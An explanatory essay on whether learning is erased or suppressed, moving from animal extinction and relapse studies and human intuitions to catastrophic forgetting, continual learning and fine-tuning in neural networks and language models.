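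Bouton's review also describes a problem with using relearning speed to test for erasure. Rats that have had very many extinction trials sometimes relearn a fear more slowly than rats learning it for the first time, even when other tests show that the old learning survives. He suggests that these rats keep recalling extinction, which holds the fear back, and he notes that they relearn faster in a different box. Slow relearning is therefore weaker evidence of erasure, though fast relearning is still good evidence that some learning has survived. The mice in Jeong and colleagues' sugar-water experiment also relearned slowly, which could reflect either erasure or strong suppression. Testing them in a new place would help to tell the two apart.

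### What an error-correcting rule predicts

The best-known mathematical model of conditioning appears to make the opposite prediction. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published it in 1972. It gives each signal an associative strength V, which measures how strongly the animal expects the outcome when the signal appears. After each trial, the strength of every signal that was present changes as follows:

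new V = old V + learning rate × (actual outcome − expected outcome)

This is the delta rule applied to conditioning. V is the weight, the input is 1 if the signal is present and 0 if it is absent, and the outcome is the target. If a rat has learned to expect the shock fully, V is 1. When the tone then comes without the shock, the outcome is 0 and the error is −1, so with a learning rate of 0.3, V drops to 0.7. It falls to 0.49 on the second trial, 0.34 on the third, and below 0.03 by the tenth. Since V is the only thing this version of the model stores about the tone, a rat whose V has reached zero is identical in the model to one that never heard the tone before a shock. The model therefore predicts that the learning is erased, and it has no mechanism that could make the fear return after two weeks in a cage.

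*The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) calls this prediction the model's main weakness and says researchers widely accept that it is wrong. The idea of learning from error has more support. *Rethinking Extinction* (Dunsmoor, Niv and colleagues, 2015) notes that certain dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in proportion to the difference between the reward an animal expects and the one it gets, and that interfering with these neurons affects conditioning. Most of this evidence concerns rewards, and the evidence for unpleasant outcomes is mixed. Still, it suggests that the problem may be how little the simple version of the model stores, rather than its rule of learning from error.

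Delamater and Westbrook (2013), in *Psychological and Neural Mechanisms of Experimental Extinction*, defend the rule by arguing that all four return effects are compatible with partial erasure of the old learning combined with new learning that inhibits it. This is because the animal also sees, smells and feels the box whenever it hears the tone, and the rule can assign a strength to the box as well.

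Suppose the rat learned its fear in one box, with the tone at 1, and now undergoes extinction in a new box whose strength starts at zero. The rat's expectation of shock is the sum of the two strengths, and each error changes both:

| Extinction trials so far | Strength of tone | Strength of new box | Expected shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0.16 |
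| 3 | 0.53 | −0.47 | 0.06 |
| Many | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

The new box becomes a safety signal. Once its strength cancels the tone's remaining strength, the rat expects no shock, so the error is zero and learning stops. By then the tone has lost only half its strength. If the rat then hears the tone in a third box, without the safety signal, it expects half a shock and its fear returns. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022) build on the same mechanism to model the return of fear after therapy, and also conclude that safety signals in the surroundings prevent total erasure.

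This answers the objection that an error-correcting rule must erase, but only if the rule is modified. Between tones, the rat sits in a box whose strength is −0.5, and no shock comes. The unmodified rule counts the difference as an error and pushes the box's strength back towards zero. The next tone is then alarming again, and loses more of its strength. After enough rounds, both strengths would reach zero and the fear would be erased. Modellers can prevent this by setting negative expectations to zero, on the grounds that an animal cannot expect less than no shock.

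Renewal is also difficult for the rule to explain. In one experiment, rats underwent extinction of two signals, each in its own box. Both boxes should then have been equally good safety signals, but the rats showed more fear when they met a signal in the other signal's box than in its own. They had apparently learned that each signal was harmless in its own box. The rule can reproduce this if the input includes a separate number for each combination of signal and place. Spontaneous recovery requires a further assumption, such as that inhibition fades with time, because a rat that returns to the same box after two weeks still has the box as a safety signal.

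### When extinction might erase

Bouton's account and Delamater and Westbrook's both hold that some of the original learning survives extinction, but they differ over whether any is erased. Dunsmoor and colleagues observe that spontaneous recovery is seldom complete and that the returning fear fades again quickly. This could mean that extinction has erased part of the original learning, but it could equally mean that inhibition has become stronger. They add that researchers had no positive sign of erasure at the time, only the absence of recovery. A fear memory also has several parts, such as what the shock felt like, when it comes and how alarming the tone is, and extinction may erase one, inhibit another and leave a third unchanged.

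Several experiments have looked for conditions that determine whether extinction erases a fear memory, starting with the delay before extinction. *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time since fear acquisition* (Myers, Ressler and Davis, 2006) reports that fear returned moderately to strongly in rats that waited 24 to 72 hours between learning and extinction, but little or not at all in rats that waited ten minutes to an hour. This fits the idea that a fresh memory is easier to erase. But the rats whose fear returned fully after ten days had also undergone extinction only an hour after learning, so a short delay cannot be enough by itself.

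The amount of extinction may matter too. *Amount of fear extinction changes its underlying mechanisms* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2017) examined two parts of the rat brain involved in extinction, the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala. It found that inhibition prevailed after one session, and that erasure became more prominent after repeated sessions. This seems to conflict with the renewal that Bouton reports after more than 160 trials. Perhaps spreading trials over several sessions has an effect that a large number of trials does not, or perhaps changes in the amygdala imperfectly predict what the rat will do in another box.

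Latent-cause models offer a more general explanation, in which the animal tries to work out what kind of situation it is in. When a tone that always preceded shock stops doing so, the animal may infer that the old situation still holds and its expectation was wrong, or that it has entered a new situation with different rules. It revises the old association only to the extent that it believes the old situation still holds. In a simplified version with a learning rate of 0.3, an animal that is 90 per cent sure the situation is new would lower the old association's strength from 1 to 0.97 instead of 0.7, and most of its learning would go into a new association. Gershman and colleagues combine the delta rule with this inference, so their model can both preserve old associations and overwrite them.

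The theory predicts that gradual extinction should alter the original memory more than abrupt extinction does, because a gradual change gives the animal less reason to suspect a new situation. Bouton's theory does not obviously predict this. In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, Kennedy, Lee and colleagues report that when the change from conditioning to extinction was gradual, extinction resisted the procedures that normally restore the fear. This is the best evidence here that animals sometimes revise old knowledge rather than only add to it, although a lack of recovery is indirect evidence.

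### Reopening an old memory

Some researchers think that recalling a memory makes it unstable for a short time, and that it can be changed until the brain stabilises it again. They call this restabilising reconsolidation. Gershman and colleagues describe an early experiment in which animals learned to fear a signal and received an electroconvulsive shock the next day. Only the animals that had met the signal again just before the shock lost their fear. Interest in the idea revived when other researchers got a similar result by reminding animals of the signal and then injecting the amygdala with a drug that stops cells from making proteins.

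Neither method suits a clinic, so a behavioural version attracted much attention. Monfils and colleagues in rats, and Schiller and colleagues in people, presented the feared signal once, waited between ten minutes and an hour, and then ran ordinary extinction. The learners showed less fear afterwards than those who had extinction without the reminder. This is puzzling, because the reminder is one more signal without a shock. In the latent-cause explanation by Gershman and colleagues, the reminder and the pause make the old situation seem to be back, so the extinction trials that follow revise the old association. In an addiction study, *A novel UCS memory retrieval-extinction procedure to inhibit relapse to drug seeking*, rats that had a reminder an hour before each extinction session sought cocaine less, both after a new dose and after a 28-day break.

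The replication record for fear is poor. Luyten and Beckers (2017), in *A preregistered, direct replication attempt of the retrieval-extinction effect in cued fear conditioning in rats*, did not find the benefit. Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, repeated the human experiment with a preregistered plan and found no lasting reduction in fear. Chalkia and other colleagues also reanalysed Schiller's original data and found that the effect depended on which participants were excluded. These failures do not refute the drug experiments, which are separate evidence, but they do mean that the behavioural method is not an established way of erasing human fear.

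Even a reliable effect would leave open whether the procedure damages the memory or only inhibits it. *Interference Conditions of the Reconsolidation Process in Humans* describes the usual test, in which researchers try to bring the memory back by changing the context. If it returns, they conclude that the procedure only inhibited it, and if it doesn't, that the procedure damaged it. The first inference is sound, but Dunsmoor and colleagues raise a problem for the second, which is that very strong inhibition could also prevent a return. Gershman and colleagues avoid the word "reconsolidation" for the findings because it assumes a disputed theory, and instead refer to memory modification after retrieval.

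### Why animals would keep what no longer works

If extinction mostly preserves old learning, that learning may still be useful to the animal. Anselme and Güntürkün propose that relapse is an evolved way of searching. A laboratory rat wastes its effort when it returns to a lever that the experimenter has permanently disconnected from food, but in the wild, food that has run out often comes back. Bumblebees and hummingbirds leave flowers they have emptied and return when the nectar has had time to refill, which looks like spontaneous recovery. Little egrets, which hunt fish that hide from them, time their returns to a pond in much the same way. An animal that erased its knowledge of a good feeding place after one failure would have to discover it again.

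The account also covers early extinction, when animals often respond more. A pigeon that no longer gets food for pecking a key pecks faster for a while, and a badger that finds nothing with one foreleg starts to dig with both. Anselme and Güntürkün sum up the strategy as trying harder, later or differently. They think that animals in nature rarely face the permanent loss that an experiment imposes, so there would have been little selection pressure for the ability to give up a behaviour completely.

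This is a good explanation of why old knowledge persists, but much of the support for it comes from similarities in behavior. A bee that returns to a flower because it remembers how long nectar takes to refill may be using a quite different mechanism from a rat that freezes after two weeks. Anselme and Güntürkün acknowledge that the parallel for renewal is loose, since the circumstances that make wild animals stop, such as nightfall or a predator, matter to the animals in their own right. They also predict that species living on renewable food should show strong recovery, and that desert rodents that eat seeds scattered by the wind should show less. They say their framework would fail if ecology made no such difference. Comparing these species would provide far better evidence than the similarities do.

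One neural network showed renewal without being programmed to. It controlled a simulated animal that learned a task in one context and underwent extinction in another, and the learned behavior came back when the animal returned to the first context. The effect depended on how the network trained, because it disappeared when the network did not reuse stored records of past experience during training.

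### Beliefs that survive a science education

Beliefs might behave differently from conditioned fear, which is a simple kind of knowledge. A child who thinks that the sun goes round the earth and then studies astronomy seems to have replaced one belief with another. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2012) tested this in *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions*. They asked 150 university students to judge, as quickly as they could, whether 200 statements were true or false. The statements came from ten fields, including astronomy, evolution, fractions and germs. For half of them, intuition and science gave the same answer, as with "The moon revolves around the Earth", which is true on both views. For the other half the answers differed, as with "The Earth revolves around the sun", which is scientifically true but intuitively false.

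In all ten fields, the students were slower and less accurate when intuition and science conflicted. The paired statements used the same concepts, so the difference is hard to attribute to unfamiliar words. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that the early theories survive for years beside the scientific ones that contradict them. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, found the same pattern in older adults who had left school decades earlier.

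These delays show that something competes with the scientific answer, but not that it is the belief the person held as a child. The sun still appears to cross the sky every day, and people still say that it rises, so an adult may be forming the intuition anew rather than retrieving it from memory. The students may also have learned some of the science badly. The experiment did not test the same people before and after instruction, which would be the direct way to track a belief over time.

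Brain imaging gives some further support to the idea of suppression. In *Differences in Brain Activation Between Novices and Experts in Science During a Task Involving a Common Misconception in Electricity* (2014), Masson, Potvin and colleagues showed simple circuits to physics students and to students who had studied little science. Some of the circuits were wrong in a way that many people accept, such as a bulb that lights up with only one wire. When judging these circuits, the physics students had more activity than the novices in frontal areas that researchers associate with inhibition. This is what we would expect if experts still have the misconception and suppress it. But the same areas are active in many other demanding tasks, so the scans alone cannot establish that the experts were suppressing a misconception.

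### The advice to unlearn first

Managers and consultants often say that people and companies must unlearn old ways before they can learn new ones. In the management literature, this idea comes largely from Bo Hedberg's 1981 chapter *How organizations learn and unlearn*, which treats discarding obsolete knowledge as just as important as acquiring new knowledge. Howells and Scholderer (2016) call unlearning "an empirically unwarranted concept from psychology" in the subtitle of their paper *Forget unlearning?* They argue that the concept derives from a hypothesis about why learning one list of words makes people forget another, and that psychologists' experiments had failed to support this hypothesis before management writers adopted it.

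Management writers may mean something else by unlearning. *Organizational unlearning* (Tsang and Zahra, 2008) defines it as discarding old routines to make way for new ones. A company can do this by withdrawing a form, closing a department or switching off a computer system, and the routine is then gone in a way that few memories ever are. But the employees may still remember the old form. The advice goes wrong when it assumes that they must also forget the old routine.

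The advice to unlearn before learning implies that people must lose their old knowledge, and that they must lose it first. The evidence on extinction and counterconditioning counts against both claims. The old response does have to stop where it would clash with the new one, but rats that stop fearing a tone when it starts to precede food still keep the fear in memory. Learning about the food displaces the fear, without a separate stage of forgetting beforehand. The students who answered correctly but more slowly about the sun also suggest that people can use new knowledge while an old intuition still competes with it.

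Bouton's recommendations to therapists would serve a manager or a teacher better than advice to make people unlearn first. He suggests practising the new response in the places where the old one causes trouble, in several places if possible, spacing the sessions out, and providing reminders afterwards. Each recommendation has some support, though he warns that practising in several places reduces relapse but does not rule it out. A driver who has moved from Britain to France would therefore do well to practise on many different roads, and to expect her habit of driving on the left to return on a quiet one. She does not need to try to forget how to drive in Britain first.

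## Why networks forget when tasks come one after another

People and animals that learn something new about a familiar signal usually keep much of what they knew before, but a neural network may not. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported that a network could lose everything it had learned within a few rounds of new training, an effect now known as catastrophic forgetting. It is the best-known case in which networks don't behave as a comparison with people would suggest.

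### Sums and word lists

McCloskey and Cohen taught a network to add, in an experiment that French (1999) reviews in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The network first practised the 17 sums that include a one, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9, until it got them all right. It then trained only on the 17 sums that include a two, and its score on the first set collapsed:

| Training trials on the twos | Ones still correct |
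|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| Up to 5 | 20% |
| Up to 10 | 1% |
| 15 | 0% |

(Two sums, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, belong to both sets, so the zero presumably refers to the other fifteen.)

The new sums do not contradict the old ones, so one network could in principle answer them all correctly. As in the linear memory, the damage came from the order of training. French traces the problem to the single set of shared weights. He adds that sharing weights also lets networks generalise, so engineers cannot simply remove it.

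McCloskey and Cohen compared their networks with people using experiments that Barnes and Underwood published in 1959. People learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. This should cause more forgetting than the sums did, because each syllable has two competing answers. People forgot more of the first list as they practised the second, but French describes the loss as relatively gradual. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a task modelled on this one, it again forgot abruptly. Ratcliff tested networks of several types and sizes in 1990 and also found that new learning could wipe out well-learned material.

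These networks therefore do not learn as people do, at least in how fast new learning displaces old. But the comparison is uneven, because Barnes and Underwood's subjects had been learning words all their lives, while the network had no training before its first sum. French reports that McRae and Hetherington found that interference disappeared if they first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain. New items then resembled what the network had already learned and disrupted it little. Some of the gap between the people and the network may thus reflect differences in prior learning.

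Animals do not always forget gradually either. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after a trial began, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They learned the 40-second interval no faster the second time, as if the 8-second training had wiped it out. Other rats learned both intervals from the start, in a mix of 8-second and 40-second trials, and could later switch quickly between the two. French thinks a simple network would behave almost exactly this way. Slow relearning is weak evidence of erasure, as Bouton's rats showed, but the result suggests that the order of training can matter for animals much as it does for networks.

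### A fast store and a slow one

If the brain also stores knowledge in shared connections, something must usually protect it. The most influential proposal is the theory of complementary learning systems, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) set out in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. They argue that the brain learns quickly in the hippocampus and slowly in the neocortex, the folded outer layer that does much of the work of perception, thought and language. The woman who read about Nur-Sultan on a train can serve as an example:

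1. Reading the report produces a pattern of activity across her neocortex. The connections there change a little, but too little for her to recall the report later.
2. A compressed version of the pattern reaches the hippocampus, where connections change much more. Few neurons take part, and each responds to a particular combination of features, so the patterns for two similar train journeys overlap very little.
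3. The next day, someone asks her about Kazakhstan. The question revives part of the pattern, the hippocampus fills in the rest and sends it back to the neocortex, and she answers "Nur-Sultan".
4. The hippocampus also revives the pattern when she thinks about the report, rests or sleeps. Each time, the connections in the neocortex change a little more.
5. These revivals come in between other experiences and memories, so the neocortex learns the new fact interleaved with old material. Eventually it can produce the fact without the hippocampus. If she has met the fact in many settings by then, she may no longer remember the train.

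On this account, the neocortex has to learn slowly so that it can pick out what many experiences have in common. McClelland and colleagues illustrate this with a network that David Rumelhart had designed to learn facts about plants and animals. Given "robin can", it had to output "grow", "move" and "fly". They trained it with 500 passes through the whole mixed set of facts, changing the weights only slightly each time. The network came to represent similar living things by similar patterns of activity, although nobody had specified which ones were similar.

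The best evidence for the theory comes from brain damage. Rats that lost the hippocampal system within a day of an experience later performed at chance on tests of it, whereas rats that lost it later did much better. A gradual decline in memories' dependence on the hippocampus can explain why the damaged animals remembered older events better than recent ones, but simple fading cannot. In some people with severe damage, the loss reaches back 15 years or more. Recordings from rats add some support, because hippocampal neurons that fired together while a rat explored a place tended to fire together in its sleep afterwards, but not in its sleep beforehand. McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that there was little direct evidence for the next step, in which the hippocampus revives patterns in the neocortex. They called their account provisional, and it still isn't universally accepted.

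This comparison uses networks to draw conclusions about people, whereas most in this field do the reverse. Networks with one set of weights lose old knowledge when they learn new things quickly, so a neocortex that stores knowledge in a similar way would need a separate system for fast learning. Evidence from brain damage supports the existence of two systems independently of the network results, but the explanation of why there are two depends on the analogy. That explanation would still hold if brains cannot run backpropagation, because the linear memory had only one layer, needed no backpropagation and still suffered interference. It does depend on whether memories in the neocortex share connections to a similar extent as those in the networks.

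The rats that learned the two intervals are hard for the theory to explain, because rats also have a hippocampus. The hippocampus may not have been involved, though. McClelland and colleagues list some simple forms of conditioning as learning that survives damage to it, and learning when to press a lever for food may be one of these forms.

### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

Engineers turned this theory's idea of interleaving into a method called replay. They keep some examples from earlier tasks and mix them into the training data for the new one. With replay, McCloskey and Cohen's network would have practised some of the ones alongside the twos, so the updates would have taken account of errors on both. *Rethinking Memory in Continual Learning* (Zhang, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2026) still counts storing and replaying old examples among the fundamental ways to reduce forgetting.

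Replay in machines usually relies on exact copies of old examples, which take more storage and computation as tasks multiply. Brains face a similar difficulty, since nobody could go over a lifetime of memories every night. A group at the University of California, Irvine, that included Bruce McNaughton, one of the theory's three originators, looked for a way to replay less. UC Irvine's *Solving Algorithm 'Amnesia' Reveals Clues to How We Learn* reports that networks learned new material without forgetting when the researchers interleaved only a small part of the old material, mainly items similar to the new ones. The linear memory would lead us to expect this, because interference there depended on overlap. The researchers suggest that the result may also explain why experts learn new things in their field faster than novices do, but they tested only networks.

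Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, does without old examples while the network learns the new task. It discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for the old one. Suppose a network has learned task A and is about to learn task B. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the quantity that training then tries to minimise:

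L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ F_i × (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

θ stands for all the weights, and L_B is the ordinary error on task B. The rest is a penalty for moving away from the weights that worked for A. θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,i is its value at the end of training on A. F_i, the weight's Fisher information, measures how sensitive the network's predictions on A are to that weight. Σ adds up the penalty over all the weights, and λ sets how important protecting A is relative to learning B.

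Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1 after task A. Task A depends only on the first weight, so F is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Task B requires the weights to add up to 4. Ordinary gradient descent would raise both to 2 and worsen performance on A. With the penalty, the best solution leaves the first weight at 1 and raises the second to 3, which works for both tasks.

If A depended on both weights, with F equal to 1 for each, neither weight would be free to change for B. With squared error for B and λ set to 4, the minimum would lie at 1.5 for each weight. Their sum would be 3 instead of 4, and both would have moved away from the values that A needs. When two tasks need conflicting values for the same weights, the penalty can only divide the error between them.

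Elastic weight consolidation also blocks some harmless changes, because it penalises changes to each weight separately, even when their effects cancel out. The word "consolidation" has a different meaning in McClelland and colleagues' theory, where it refers to memories gradually becoming independent of the hippocampus. Elastic weight consolidation only makes some weights harder to change, and has no second store.

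### Why moderately similar tasks can do the most damage

Several experiments have found that a network forgets most when the new task is moderately similar to the old one, not when the two are least alike. Evron and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models. Lee and colleagues offer an explanation for networks with two layers, which can reuse what they have learned in more complicated ways than linear models can.

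The researchers trained a small "student" network to imitate two "teacher" networks, one after the other. Each teacher had one hidden unit, a node between input and output that responds to a particular feature. The student had two hidden units and a separate output for each task, so it had room to learn both teachers perfectly. They could set the similarity between the teachers from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

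While learning from the first teacher, the student came to rely on one hidden unit and left the other almost unused. If the second teacher was unrelated to the first, the student mostly used the spare unit and left the first unit nearly intact. If the teachers were identical, the student kept using the first unit, which did no harm because it was already right. If the teachers were moderately similar, the first unit was useful enough for the second task that training adjusted it, while the spare unit made up the difference. The adjusted unit then no longer suited the first task.

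Lee and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's saying that a person with only a hammer is tempted to treat everything as a nail. A screw is similar enough to a nail that the person hammers it and breaks it. They found similar signs in networks that classified pictures of clothing, which relied mainly on one or two units for the first task. The more alike the two tasks were, the more the network relied on the same units for both.

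Neither standard remedy, replay or elastic weight consolidation, was best in every case. Replay worked far better when the teachers were unrelated or identical, but worse across a range of moderate similarity, even when the student saw one old example for every new one. In that range, replay was so slow that it was better to wipe the student's weights and train it on both tasks from scratch. Replay may therefore struggle with the related material that most needs protection. This is compatible with the finding from Irvine, which concerns the choice of old examples to replay. However, the student was tiny, and a network with thousands of hidden units has more ways to avoid the conflict between tasks.

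### How much large models forget

The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) states that deep networks almost completely lack the human ability to learn one thing after another. Andrew Lampinen disputes this for today's large language models in the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026). Developers train these models in stages on very different material, first on general text, then on selected answers, then by reinforcement learning. He argues that this would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before.

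Lampinen attributes the improvement mainly to size and pretraining. Larger networks forget less, partly because their updates for different tasks overlap less. Pretrained networks forget less than networks trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with size. McRae and Hetherington had already found in 1993 that pretraining reduces forgetting in small networks. Lampinen also mentions common precautions, such as training only some of a model's weights or penalising it for drifting too far from its original answers.

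The argument from training in stages does show that the abilities developers care about survive well enough to be useful. But developers choose their data and precautions to preserve those abilities, and they may not notice when a model loses abilities they do not test. Lampinen himself says that large models have substantially reduced forgetting but not eliminated it.

How much a model forgets also depends on how it learns the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on answers someone else has written. In separate experiments, they taught a language model with three billion weights to do mathematics, answer science questions and use software tools. They also taught a larger model to pick up a can with a simulated robot arm. For each method they trained dozens of versions with different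 settings, so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They tested the language models afterward on unrelated abilities such as general knowledge, following instructions and writing code.

Reinforcement learning left these older abilities almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but damaged the old ones. The damage was worst in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp loss on the old ones.

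The explanation that Shenfeld and colleagues propose turns on how far the model's answers to the new task move from those it would have given before. In a simplified experiment, a small network looked at handwritten digits and only had to get odd or even right, so any even digit was a correct answer to a picture of a 4. Suppose the network at first answers "4" with a probability of 0.4, "8" with 0.1 and "9" with 0.5. The first two answers are correct. Here are two ways to become perfect:

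| Answer | At first | After reinforcement learning | After training on the answer "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| "8" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| "9" | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

The last row measures how far the new probabilities are from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In this direction, each answer contributes its new probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and the divergence is the sum of these contributions. An answer whose new probability is zero contributes nothing.

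Reinforcement learning trains the network on its own answers. The network produces "4" four times as often as "8", so "4" gets most of the reinforcement. In the idealised case that Shenfeld and colleagues analyse, the network reaches the correct solution closest to where it began, as in the table. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the network towards the answers its teacher chose, even if the network was unlikely to produce them.

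The network in the digit experiment had already learned to recognise clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that ability it lost. The KL divergence on the digits alone accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71 per cent for the language models. (They used the version that swaps the old and new probabilities, which predicted forgetting slightly better than the one above.) The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent in the digit experiment, since large changes sometimes did no harm and small ones sometimes did a lot. This is direct evidence against the missing premise in the argument from shared weights, which is that any change to the weights that hold a piece of knowledge destroys it.

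Reinforcement learning is not essential for this protection. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct answers would shift the digit network least. When they trained the network on those answers by supervised fine-tuning, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Lai and colleagues also found in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but had attributed this to its use of wrong answers as negative examples. When Shenfeld and colleagues tested that idea on the science questions, a method that learned only from the model's own correct answers still protected old abilities, but one that used wrong answers from another model did not. This favours Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation. However, they do not know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge, and they did not test models as large as the leading commercial ones.

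### What current models still lack

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and AI researchers disagree about how hard it will be to achieve. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a huge problem that nobody would solve within a few years. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought it might prove easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In May of that year Lampinen still thought people were better at it than AI.

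He thinks research on forgetting concentrated on the wrong problem. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and it may deepen her understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have also trained on a vast number of tasks, but they may not pick up a new field as efficiently as that background would suggest. They can often learn a task well from their current input, yet there is no general method for carrying what they learned into later conversations. McCloskey and Cohen's experiment did not examine either ability. It measured how new training affected old answers, so a network could score perfectly without using what it learned about the ones to learn the twos faster.

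Later tests have often been narrow too. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, a 2025 position paper, criticises the field for relying on tasks in which a network learns to sort inputs into a growing number of categories. It argues that methods that do well on these tasks may not work as well elsewhere. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) question the ideal researchers commonly adopt, a learner that keeps everything as if it had trained on all its tasks together. They argue that putting retention first can make it harder to adapt in a changing environment.

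Much current work avoids changing the weights. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe that the field now largely treats continual learning as managing context, or choosing what to put in the model's input. For example, a model can write notes and look them up in later conversations. Notes cannot cause the kind of forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen found, since the weights don't change. But a model can only read a limited amount at a time, and Lampinen doubts that notes and stored documents will be enough by themselves.

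One addition he discusses is training the model to answer without its notes as it would have answered with them, which moves the lesson into the weights. He says cost and technical difficulty are often obstacles, especially if each user is to have a separately updated model. If developers start updating models this way during use, the old experiments will become more relevant again, because the model would learn one thing after another, in an order set by its users, without automatically practicing the old material. Large pretrained models should cope much better than a network that knew only 17 sums, but coping with a few carefully planned stages of training doesn't mean they would cope with thousands of these updates.

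Lampinen adds that an AI system may not need continual learning for any particular purpose. A model that learns a new area of mathematics less efficiently than a mathematician might still make discoveries in it. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a talk given to researchers in the field, warns that continual learning would also create problems, because many methods for evaluating AI systems and making them behave as intended assume a single model that does not change. If the weights keep changing after release, developers will have to repeat their safety tests, because a model that passed them in January may have learned and forgotten a good deal by June.

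## Whether fine-tuning erases old behaviour or hides it

After fifteen rounds of practice on new sums, McCloskey and Cohen's network got none of its old sums right, but that score cannot show whether they had been erased or only suppressed. The same question arises when a language model stops giving an answer, or stops refusing a dangerous request, after fine-tuning. Since 2024, several groups have looked for the old knowledge inside the network. They mostly find that it outlasts the behaviour, often by a lot, although the most recent work also shows some of it eventually disappearing.

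### Three things fine-tuning could do

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, set out three possibilities for a model that developers have fine-tuned to stop using an ability. The model may keep the ability and learn a small correction on top of it, which the paper calls a wrapper and which would be a form of suppression. It may lose the ability altogether, which would be erasure. Or it may make more use of another ability it already had, which would be displacement.

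To test whether fine-tuning erases old behaviour or hides it, the researchers needed a model whose abilities they knew. They trained a small transformer on strings of letters, mostly to count the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could give the right answer by counting *a* and adding one, without learning to count *b*. When the model had hardly practised counting *b* in pretraining, it took this shortcut. It did well on strings with exactly one more *b* than *a*, but badly on other strings.

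If the ability to count *a* survived fine-tuning, removing the added step should bring it back. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons made the model better at counting *a* again and worse at counting *b*. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity, could still recover the count of *a*. In a second set-up, the researchers used a tool called Tracr to translate a counting program into a transformer's weights. After fine-tuning to count *b*, this model generally still attended to the letter *a*. The exceptions came at a learning rate ten times higher, which changed the attention pattern in one condition and made the probe less accurate in another.

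They also retrained the models on the old task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Models that had practised counting *b* often enough in pretraining recovered the old ability within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had taken the shortcut needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned only to count *b* needed 4,500, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. That difference is not large, so for the models that had taken the shortcut, the results of deleting neurons are better evidence than the retraining results.

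A wrapper was easy to learn in this experiment, because adding one to an existing count was all it took. Stories are a less convenient case. The researchers trained small language models to write simple children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They compared them with a model that had never seen a twist, and counted how many stories had one as each model learned (or relearned) to write them:

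| Training steps on twists | Fine-tuned to stop writing twists | Never saw twists in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models could not be told apart by counting twists at the start, but the difference was clear after 30 steps. The table shows results for the most thorough of three fine-tuning methods, at the higher learning rate. With the other two methods, 31 to 69 per cent of stories still had twists at the start. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on very few stories, but the fine-tuned models were ahead at 30 steps with every method.

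### Old answers lost within 150 steps

Facts allow a cleaner test than skills, because a model that has not learned a person's birthday cannot work it out. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used 200,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. The researchers pretrained a language model on statements about 100,000 of them, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people. This first task taught the model how to answer questions but no new facts. The second task was to answer questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its earlier training.

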